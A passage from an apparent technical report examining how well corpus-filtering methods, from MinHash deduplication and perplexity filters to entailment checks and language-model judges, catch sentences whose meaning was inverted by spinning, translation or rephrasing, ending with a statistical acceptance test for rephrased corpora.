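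A lost "not" barely changes any of these measures. It shortens a 500-word page by 0.2% and leaves the language, symbols and layout unchanged. Spun and machine-translated pages also pass unless they come from a blocked site or contain a listed spam phrase.

### Why spun copies escape near-duplicate removal

The simplest search for duplicates finds only exact copies. For *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web text, the builders lowercased each document, collapsed its spaces and computed a hash, a short code that changes if even one letter changes. A copy that has lost a "not" gets a different hash, so it stays in the corpus.

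To find near-duplicates, builders usually calculate Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct word sequences that two pages share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so they use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence on a page into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity.

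The pipeline for *MoganBERT-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If their similarity is *s*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

The table applies this formula to the overlap that Zhang and colleagues measured between articles spun with The Best Spinner. They compared four-word sequences. MoganBERT-TR's builders used five-word sequences, which would generally lower both the overlap and the chance of a match.

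| Pair of pages | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| A 500-word page and a copy that has lost one "not" (calculated) | 98.2% | Over 99.9% |
| FineWeb's target for near-duplicates | 75% | 77% |
| Spun copies, highest score | 60.7% | 23% |
| Spun copies, one word in three, up to three synonyms | 47.5% | 3.6% |
| Spun copies, lowest score | 21.1% | 0.006% |
| Unrelated articles | 20.1% | 0.004% |

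Most spun copies therefore go undetected, and the most heavily altered ones score about the same as unrelated articles. The 20% score for unrelated articles is surprisingly high, since two texts on different subjects should share few four-word sequences. Standard text from the article directory may have raised all the scores. If so, the true overlap between spun copies is even lower.

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 between training documents, and warns that paraphrases and translations can score low. Plagiarism checkers that search for matching text have the same weakness. Wahle and colleagues found that Turnitin matched 98.7% of text copied from Wikipedia, but only 30.2% after SpinBot rewrote it.

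In the first row of the table, the copy differs from its source only by a lost "not". Near-duplicate removal will find such a pair and delete one page, but it cannot identify the correct one. Olmo 3 kept the most recently crawled page in each group. Because rewrites appear after their sources, this rule may favour the inverted copy unless the crawler revisited the source after crawling the copy.

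### Matching the words a spinner never changes

DSpin, the program Zhang and colleagues used to count spun pages, can match spun copies despite their low overlap because it compares only words that are not in the spinner's dictionary. On this measure, spun copies scored between 75% and 98%, and unrelated articles scored 28%. In another test, DSpin matched all 600 spun articles to their sources.

A page has few such words, so two different pages can match by chance, particularly if they contain foreign text or symbols. DSpin's second check compares the remaining words and counts two as equal if the dictionary links them directly or through one other synonym. Spun copies scored 77% to 93% on this check and unrelated articles scored 59%, so Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 70%.

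The method depends on having the spinner's dictionary. A spinner's makers could change the dictionary often or keep it on their own servers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in that case, researchers could spin the same text many times and record which words never change. They didn't test the method on the output of other known spinners. Round-trip translation and language models have no such dictionary, but names and numbers might take the place of the unchanged words because a rewriter has less reason to change them.

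Once related pages have been grouped, their dates can help identify the source. In groups that contained one article from the GoArticles directory and at least one wiki page, Zhang and colleagues found that 92% of the wiki pages appeared well after the article. A builder who kept the oldest page in each group would often keep the source.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It equals *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity filter removes pages that score too high. The pipeline for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, still includes such a filter.

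Dropping a "not" changes a page's perplexity score only slightly, and sometimes improves it. Suppose a page has 500 tokens and an average loss of 3, which gives a perplexity of 20.09. If the model gave the "not" a probability of 1.8%, that token had a loss of 4. Deleting it lowers the perplexity to 20.05 if nothing else changes, so the inverted page scores slightly better than the original. If the deletion also made the rest of the page harder to predict, adding 10 to the total loss, perplexity would still rise only to 20.45, and no sensible threshold would separate pages with such similar scores.

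In the nearest test, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added negations rather than removing them. Their paper, *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, describes inserting negations into a growing share of the sentences in Wikipedia paragraphs. It doesn't list perplexity among the measures that failed this test, so the average score evidently got worse as negations accumulated. But the test covered many added negations across 1,000 paragraphs, and a filter for inversions would have to detect one missing negation on one page.

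He and colleagues also found that bad text can get better (lower) perplexity scores than real text. Random strings of common four-word phrases scored between 4.5 and 18.2, while real paragraphs scored 25.6. The medium-sized GPT-2 model gave its own writing a better score than the large version's, although a stronger model rated the large version's writing higher. A perplexity filter may therefore favour rewrites by a model related to the scoring model.

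Low perplexity isn't a sign of accuracy either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds no correlation between the perplexity of generated texts on scientific topics and their scores for factual accuracy. Models trained with a method that protects private data often wrote more predictable text than ordinary models, but got more facts wrong.

### Learned quality scores

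Many builders now rely on a classifier that scores the quality of each page. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain the usual method. A builder trains the classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, then keeps the pages that look most like the good set. An ideal classifier would give a page this score:

score = P(page in the good set) / (P(page in the good set) + P(page in the web set))

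Losing one "not" should change both probabilities by a similar factor, so the score would barely move. This is an inference, but it fits Nait Saada and colleagues' conclusion that such scores mostly reflect style and subject.

The classifier may also be poor at detecting negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) reports that measures that use language models to compare a text with a reference were insensitive to negation, though further training improved them. Quality classifiers often use similar models, but without a reference.

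Rewriting can even raise a page's score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information, then scored both versions with three classifiers.

| Average score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
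| Rewritten pages | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed even though their originals had scored 2 or less. The experiment tested style rather than negation, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewriting must have introduced inaccuracies. Their three classifiers read at most 512 tokens, so an inversion after that point can't affect the score.

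Some filters are trained partly on judgements of accuracy. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, used a language model to grade 250,000 pages from each of two collections on criteria that included factual reliability, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. The classifier might penalise a page that denies a famous fact, but it cannot check what a regulator said about an obscure drug. It also takes only the first 512 tokens as input.

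Dataset builders also repeat the pages they consider best, which can multiply an error. One schedule in the Olmo 3 report discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times. If a polished page scored in the top 5%, a sentence on it whose meaning had been inverted would appear seven times in training.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) proposes treating a page's presence in several corpora built by different groups as another sign of quality. This doesn't confirm the page's claims, because a fluent inverted page can pass several sets of filters for the same reason it passes one.

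Researchers could test all these filters directly with little compute by deleting one "not" from each of 10,000 pages, running both versions through a published pipeline, and counting how often the decision changes. They should test polarity and attribution flips separately, since a swapped word or name might affect the scores differently.

### Detecting rewritten text

A builder could add a filter that detects rewriting. Wahle and colleagues trained several detectors on paragraphs rewritten by SpinBot, then tested them on output from SpinBot and SpinnerChief. The best detector's average F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of targets found), was 99.7% on SpinBot but only 71.6% on SpinnerChief, which was not in its training data. The number of changed words doesn't explain the whole gap, because SpinnerChief at its higher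 setting replaced about as many as SpinBot and the detectors still did worse. A detector can evidently learn to recognise one program's output very well without learning to recognise spun text in general.

Language models then made paraphrases harder to detect. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, tested detectors on paraphrases by GPT-3. Detectors trained on earlier kinds of paraphrase scored 50% to 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-3 was the best detector, at 64% to 67%, and people were right 53% of the time.

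More recent detectors, such as the one used in Visokay and colleagues' 2026 survey of the web, flag machine-written text of any kind. That detector catches most machine-written text in English but misses most of it in other languages, and it can't distinguish paraphrase from original machine writing or from light editing.

Tortured phrases are another sign of spinning, mainly the older kind. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, looked for phrases that weren't yet on any list. They hid each word in turn, had a language model trained on scientific papers predict it, and flagged the word if the model gave it a low probability. If one word in a noun phrase was flagged, they flagged the whole phrase.

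This method found 87% of the tortured phrases, with a precision of 61%. It caught "width and profundity" (for "depth"), missed "convoluted neural system" (for "convolutional neural network") and wrongly flagged "brain tumor". The test sentences came from text known to contain tortured phrases, so precision would be much lower on ordinary web pages, where such phrases are rare. The search patterns of Clausse and colleagues are a newer alternative, but all methods of this kind look for odd wording. They can mark a page as spun, but they can't identify an inverted sentence that is worded normally, such as "the drug did reduce deaths".

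### Detecting machine-translated pages

Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering out machine translation by counting the languages in which a sentence appears. This could work in smaller languages, where sentences with versions in many languages are mostly translations. In English, where such sentences are often the originals, it could remove the wrong pages, and it would miss most round-trip translation.

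Dataset builders can more safely remove pages that contain the code of a known translation plug-in, as the ParaCrawl team does with simple rules. That code shows how a page was made, so the rule doesn't depend on the quality of the writing. However, a site can translate its text before publishing it and leave no such code on the page.

### The cost of removing whole pages

Even an accurate detector discards far more sound text than inverted text. Suppose 1% of a million pages have been translated into German and back, every page has 30 sentences, and 1.4% of the sentences on the rewritten pages have a damaged negation, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that the detector flags 70% of the rewritten pages and 1% of the others.

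| | Rewritten pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Sentences removed | 210,000 | 297,000 |
| Damaged negations removed | 2,940 | 0 |

The filter removes about 171 undamaged sentences for every damaged one, and leaves 1,260 damaged sentences in place. This might be acceptable for English, because the filter removes 1.7% of the pages, while Olmo 3's builders had discarded about 96% of their original documents by the end of deduplication. Rewritten pages may also be poor training text for other reasons. But the loss would be uneven, and a local news site with an unusual style could lose all its pages.

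Detectors of spun text look for unusual word choices, so they may be especially likely to wrongly remove pages by people writing in a second language. Wahle and colleagues tested detectors on Wikipedia text and on theses by students still learning English. When SpinBot had done the rewriting, their best detector based on word vectors scored 83.5% on the theses and 89.6% on Wikipedia, a smaller gap than they had expected. The strongest neural detector did equally well on both. These scores combine false alarms and missed cases, so they don't show how often a detector would wrongly remove such writers' pages.

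Small languages have less text to lose to filtering. The Somali corpus started with 1.37 million documents, while Olmo 3's builders still had 9.7 billion after removing duplicates. If half of a language's pages are machine-translated, a filter that removed exactly those pages would halve the corpus and might remove the only pages on some medical or legal subjects.

Filters designed for larger languages can also remove good pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* notes that informal Arabic web text often has no punctuation at the end of sentences, so a rule that requires it would delete good pages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes two Arabic quality classifiers that identified none of the good documents in one test set. A third classifier, trained on different data, agreed well with human judgements on a small sample.

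### Searching for contradictions between pages

A filter may not have a page's source, but the corpus might contain it, or another copy made from it. Comparing related pages could therefore partly replace the missing source. The search would have four steps:

1. Group pages that probably share a source, using unchanged words, names or similarity of meaning.
2. Match the sentences that make the same statement.
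3. Use an entailment model, which classifies whether one text contradicts another, to flag conflicting pairs.
4. Decide which version to keep, using dates, the number of independent sources and, if necessary, a human reader.

Grouping pages by campaign makes a search for contradictions practical because it leaves far fewer pairs to compare. The 427,881 distinct wiki pages that Zhang and colleagues analysed would form about 92 billion pairs, while the largest campaign, with 716 pages, forms about 256,000. They grouped the pages to study spammers and didn't look for contradictions, so the error rate of such a search is unknown.

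Large groups are the easiest case. In the earlier hypothetical campaign, one of four wordings inverted a sentence, so 179 copies would contradict the other 537. A builder could delete that sentence from the 179 pages and keep the rest of their text. But 80% of the groups that Zhang and colleagues found in the article directory had only two pages, so there would be no majority if the pages conflicted.

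A majority can also be wrong. If one site reverses the outcome of the small-town planning dispute and another copies it, the two false reports outnumber the newspaper's true one. In that case, publication date would be a better guide than the number of reports that agree. The search should also run before near-duplicate removal, which might delete the correct page and leave nothing to contradict the inverted one.

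Most contradictions on the web probably don't come from rewriting. People disagree, and a council may reject an application in March and approve it in June. If one sentence in 7,000 is inverted and a search for contradictions wrongly flags 1% of the others, the search would produce about 70 false alarms for every inversion, even if it found every inversion. Restricting the search to pages that share a source should improve this ratio, because those pages ought to agree.

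Some inversions don't produce a contradiction. "The drug did not reduce deaths" and "The drug did not raise deaths" can both be true, and a regulator and a manufacturer can both have made the same statement. The search also can't help when a page's source and sibling copies are missing from the crawl.

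## Checks that compare a rewrite with its source

A lost "not" is hard to notice unless the rewrite is read beside the original sentence. Corpus builders who rephrase web pages have both texts, so they can compare every rewrite with its source. Anyone else has to find the source first, for example by grouping related pages and taking the oldest, or by pairing two public corpora such as FineWeb and FinePhrase.

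The checks need very different amounts of computation. Counting negation cues takes almost none, while a judge with 70 billion parameters needs about 40 times as much per token as the small model that wrote FinePhrase. The table lists the main checks from least to most computation and applies them to the running example, "The regulator said the drug did not reduce deaths". The last column is for a faithful rewrite, "The regulator said the drug failed to reduce deaths". The entries follow from how each check works, assuming the models make no mistakes.

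| Check | Negation flip ("did reduce") | Polarity flip ("did not raise") | Attribution flip ("the manufacturer said") | Faithful ("failed to reduce") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue count | Caught | Missed | Missed | False alarm |
| Name match | Missed | Missed | Missed | Passed |
| Speaker match | Missed | Missed | Caught | Passed |
| Entailment, contradictions only | Caught | Missed | Missed | Passed |
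| Entailment in both directions | Caught | Caught | Caught | Passed |
| Quality estimator | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Language-model judge | Caught | Caught, if asked about direction | Caught, if asked about speakers | Passed |

### Matching cues, names and speakers

A cue count flags a pair of sentences if one has more negation cues than the other. It catches the negation flip but misses the other two flips, which keep the "not". It also wrongly flags a change from "did not reduce" to "failed to reduce", unless "fail" is on the list of cues. But with "fail" on the list, it would wrongly flag other changes, such as "the failed bank" to "the bankrupt bank".

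These false alarms can outnumber the real errors, as they would in the Chinese-to-English translations that Tang and colleagues coded. Simple text is easier to check. Nguyen and colleagues used short sentences with one explicit negation, and their automatic check, based on negation markers, agreed with human evaluators on 96.5% of one model's outputs.

A count also misses a "not" that has moved from one verb to another. A program that parses the sentences and pairs each cue with its verb could catch this.

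Name matching lists the people, organisations and places in both texts and flags any that appear in only one. Like the WMT category for names, it misses parties without a proper name and parties that swap roles. Speaker matching is better suited to attribution flips. For each verb such as "said" or "found", a program records the speaker and the statement in both texts, then compares the records. It will raise a false alarm if the rewrite calls the regulator "the agency", unless it can link both expressions to the same body.

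### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model can test whether the source implies the rewrite and, in a second run, whether the rewrite implies the source. Together, the two results distinguish inversions from milder faults.

| Source implies rewrite | Rewrite implies source | Usual explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful | The regulator said the drug failed to reduce deaths. |
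| Yes | No | Lost detail | The regulator commented on the drug. |
| No | Yes | Added detail | The regulator said in May that the drug did not reduce deaths. |
| No | No | Something replaced | Any of the three flips |

Builders who flag only contradictions will catch the negation flip but miss the other two, where the rewrite and the source can both be true. Flagging every pair in which neither sentence entails the other catches all three flips, but it also flags some rewrites that only lose one detail and gain another.

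In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) compared a small entailment model with ten language models. Their English test has 119 source sentences, each with a good paraphrase and one that the source doesn't support, and the model has to pick the bad one. The entailment model scored an F1 of 0.90. The best language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.86 over six prompts, although it reached 0.94 when the prompt asked which paraphrase supported the source.

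They sorted the bad paraphrases into eleven types. Fourteen paraphrases had a changed negation, 16 had an antonym, 11 had a changed pronoun and 9 had a wrong name. Error rates varied between types without a clear pattern. The groups are too small to show whether meaning inversions are easier or harder to catch than other errors, since one mistake among 14 examples changes the error rate by seven percentage points. The task was also easier than filtering a corpus, because the models were told that exactly one of the two paraphrases was bad.

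Long pages are also harder to check. If a rewriter has reorganised the text, a program must first find the source passage that corresponds to each new sentence. When it picks the wrong passage, a faithful sentence will look unsupported.

### Why similarity scores miss reversals

Developers often evaluate translations and paraphrases with similarity scores, which are quick to calculate. BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share. METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of a word, and BERTScore compares word vectors.

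In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) tested the three metrics named in the title on 100 restaurant reviews. They made two versions of each review, one with a harmless one-word change and one with a one-word change that reversed the sentiment. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average scores for the two versions differed by at most three points.

| Change to the review | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
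|---|---|---|---|
| "thin crusted pizza" becomes "thin layer pizza" | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "the best" becomes "the worst" | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

BLEU treats every word as equally important. Newer versions of METEOR give less weight to function words, including "not", so a tweet translation that dropped the "not" from "may God not forgive you" still scored 0.91. BERTScore has trouble with antonyms, such as "great" and "terrible", because their vectors tend to be similar.

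BERTScore is roughly an average over words, so inversions are harder to detect in longer texts. If an inversion lowers one word's match from 1 to 0.6, the score falls by 0.04 for a ten-word sentence but by only 0.001 for a 400-word page.

RePro's similarity reward required a BERTScore of only 0.65, so a page that scored 0.75 would lose the reward only after about 100 such changes.

A threshold can also penalise good paraphrases. In Saadany and Orăsan's examples, "My love is like clouds" scored 0.52 against "Sweetie like clouds", though they judged that it conveyed the right sentiment. A translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger" scored 0.89. A cutoff of 0.65 would therefore reward the reversal but not the faithful version. This comparison is approximate because BERTScore values depend on the model that supplies the vectors.

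### Quality estimators and critical-error detectors

Corpus builders who translate text can check the results with a quality estimator, such as CometQE, which Thompson and colleagues used to score web translations. Such models differ in how well they detect small errors. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, planted errors in Chinese-to-English translations and looked at which words most influenced the scores of two scoring models, COMET and UniTE. COMET was worse at picking out wrong negations, names and numbers. They suspect this is because COMET encodes each text separately, while UniTE reads the texts together and can compare them word by word. Both models had a human reference translation, which a corpus builder would not have.

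A critical-error detector gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. Researchers usually rate these detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human labels and about 0 for guessing. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) gives the best English-to-German result in the WMT 2021 task as 0.55. The findings paper by Specia and colleagues confirms this, listing 0.546 for a team from Kyoto. The best results for the other languages were 0.511 for Czech, 0.353 for Chinese and 0.318 for Japanese.

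The same paper gives enough figures to work out what 0.546 means in practice. About 28% of the German translations contained a critical error, and the Kyoto system's F1 scores were 0.667 for one class and 0.877 for the other. The paper labels 0.877 as the score for errors, but these figures are possible only if the two labels were swapped. With that corrected, the system found about 64% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 11% of the other translations.

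Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested newer models on three English-to-German datasets. The table gives the Matthews correlation.

| | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of translations with an error | About 28% | 5.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4o with a short prompt | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| XLM-R-large, a smaller model trained for the task | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
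| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The choice of data matters more than the choice of model. Chopra and colleagues think the 2022 errors were easier to recognise than the subtler 2021 ones. SynCED-EnDe contains artificial errors that people have checked. The low agreement among the 2021 translators also limits how well any detector can match their labels. These results come from development data, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.546 on the 2021 test set.

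Back-translation, in which a reviewer reads a translation turned back into English, is a riskier check. Oksanen planted errors in agricultural machinery manuals in 24 languages and had a small model translate them back. After he trained the model on similar manuals, the share of removed negations still visible in the English fell from 85% to 66%. For instructions weakened from "must" to "should" or "may", it fell from 94% to 30%. The model had learned the usual wording of manuals and often restored it, which hid the errors.

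### Language-model judges

A judge is a language model that receives the source, the rewrite and a question about them. If the question is "Is the meaning the same?", the model has to decide which differences matter. A builder could instead ask whether the rewrite keeps every negation, the direction of every reported change and the speaker of each statement.

Early language-model judges marked many correct words as errors. In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave several models 50 English-to-German translations, each with a known critical error. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters marked the whole error in 75% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 55%. However, only 15% of the words that Llama marked, and 19% of those that GPT-3.5 marked, belonged to the errors. In a related test, adding the foreign-language source sometimes made the models' quality ratings less accurate,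 while adding a correct translation usually improved them. Such judges may therefore work better on English rewrites of English text.

Newer judges are more accurate. GPT-5.6-Terra, which Nguyen and colleagues used to judge longer, more natural sentences, agreed with human evaluators on 93.7% of one model's outputs. Even this may not be accurate enough on its own, because a judge that is wrong about 6% of sentences makes more mistakes than a rewriter that inverts 1.4% of them.

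A small model can detect errors well after training on planted ones. Oksanen trained a checker with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 pairs of texts, roughly half with an error, in at most two and a half hours on one machine. In manuals it had not trained on, the checker then caught 98% of removed negations and 93% of words replaced by their opposites. It flagged 3.4% of unmodified passages and 12.7% of passages with a harmless edit, such as a different decimal separator. Before training, it did no better than chance, catching 19% of all planted errors and flagging 19% of unmodified passages.

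The checker was much weaker on kinds of error missing from its training data. It caught between 4% and 55% of numbers that were ten times too small, depending on the training run, and missed every case where a torque in "Nm" was rewritten as "N". Anyone building such a checker would therefore need to include all three kinds of flip in the training data, in varied wording. Larger judges also miss some changes in meaning. Clef, a 2026 model from Cloudflare that Oksanen used as an alternative judge, usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent. A swap between these words created the inversion in Reagle and Gaur's spun passage about making one's opinion known.

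### Why most flagged sentences are sound

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when inversions are rare. If 1,400 of 100,000 rewritten sentences (1.4%) are inverted, a check that catches 80% of inversions and wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences will flag 1,120 inverted sentences and 4,930 of the 98,600 sound ones. Only 18.5% of the flagged sentences will be inverted. With the rates calculated for the best WMT 2021 detector, that share would be about 8%.

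Oksanen's checker had this problem on real text. It flagged 20 of 500 unmodified Finnish passages, but he found a real difference in only one. In ten of the false alarms, the checker had read an ordinary Finnish word for obligation as "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same idea in positive or restrictive wording, much like "failed to reduce".

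A second check can help in two ways, depending on how the builder combines the results. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first.

| Rule for flagging | Inverted sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Flagged sentences that are inverted | Unflagged sentences that are inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,120 | 4,930 | 18.5% | 0.30% |
| Both checks agree, independent errors | 896 | 247 | 78% | 0.51% |
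| Both checks agree, second repeats half the false alarms | 896 | 2,465 | 27% | 0.52% |
| Either check, independent errors | 1,344 | 9,614 | 12% | 0.06% |

Flagging a sentence only when both checks fail it saves reviewers' time but leaves more inversions in the corpus than flagging it when either does. The benefit of combining checks also depends on their making different mistakes. Two entailment models trained on the same data may misjudge the same sentences, so pairing an entailment model with a speaker match would work better.

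False alarms are tolerable if the builder can spare some text. Deleting everything the single check flags removes 6% of the sentences and cuts the inverted share from 1.4% to 0.3%. This removes about four sound sentences for each inverted one, compared with about 171 in the earlier example of a filter that removes whole pages without access to their sources.

Deleting a whole rewrite because of one flagged sentence would be wasteful here too. FinePhrase's texts average 360 tokens, or about 18 sentences. If the check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct sentence, independently of the others, it will flag at least one sentence in 60% of the error-free texts.

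### When to drop, repair or regenerate

Dropping a sentence works best in lists of facts, where each item stands alone. In a list of questions and answers, a question and its answer have to be dropped together. In continuous prose, the next sentence may begin with a "This" that refers to the dropped one, so it is safer to replace a faulty sentence with the corresponding source sentence than to drop it. The replacement is no longer a paraphrase, but it can't add a new error of meaning if the program has found the right source sentence.

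Automatic repair makes sense when the check has located a simple fault, such as a missing "not" or a changed speaker. The corrected sentence should go through the checks again, because the repair may turn "did reduce" into "did not reduced" or attach the new "not" to the wrong verb.

Regenerating suits texts with several flagged sentences, but repeated attempts tend to select errors the check can't detect. With the same error rates as before, 0.3% of ordinary sentences that pass are inverted. For a difficult sentence that the rewriter inverts half the time, 17% of the versions that pass are inverted. A builder should therefore stop after two or three attempts and use the source text. Regeneration may also make the corpus less varied, because a rewriter that must pass a cue-count check will tend to copy "did not reduce" and avoid "failed to reduce".

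### An acceptance test for a rephrased corpus

People have to make the final assessment, because an automatic check can't reveal what it has missed. If a builder has used a judge to train the rewriter, as Yu and Xiong did for SynPro, that judge's approval is especially weak evidence. A workable test has these steps:

1. Set the highest acceptable flip rate before looking at any results, for example 0.1% of sentences. If rephrased pages make up a third of the corpus, this allows one inversion in 3,000 of the corpus's sentences.
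2. Plant 100 flips of each kind in faithful rewrites and count how many the automatic checks catch. If they catch 80 of 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 71% to 87%. Natural errors may be harder to catch.
3. Run the checks on the corpus and drop, repair or regenerate the flagged sentences.
4. Draw a random sample from what remains, with one sentence per page. Do this separately for each prompt, since a tutorial and a list of questions may have different flip rates.
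5. Draw a further 600 negated claims from the source pages, restricted to those that reach the rewrite in some form, and 600 reported statements in the same way. Finding no flips in 600 would show with 95% confidence that the rate for that group is below 0.5%.
6. Have two people compare each sentence with its source page, without knowing whether any check flagged it earlier. A third person settles disagreements.

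The size of the main sample depends on how often the builder is willing to reject a good corpus. Under each design in the table, a corpus with a flip rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Sentences in the sample | Inversions allowed | Chance that a corpus with a flip rate of 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 55% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 87% |
| 10,600 | 5 | 98% |

At a minute per sentence, the smallest sample would take each coder 50 hours, but testing with it would mean rejecting nearly half of the corpora whose inversion rate is one-fifth of the limit. The largest sample would take each coder about 177 hours, and few of those corpora would be rejected. After a single check, 0.3% of the sentences in the earlier example's corpus would still be inverted, so it would almost certainly be rejected with either sample.

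If the corpus fails, the builder can use the errors to improve the prompt or the checks, but should draw a new sample for the next test. Repeated testing also needs a stricter standard, because a corpus with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.
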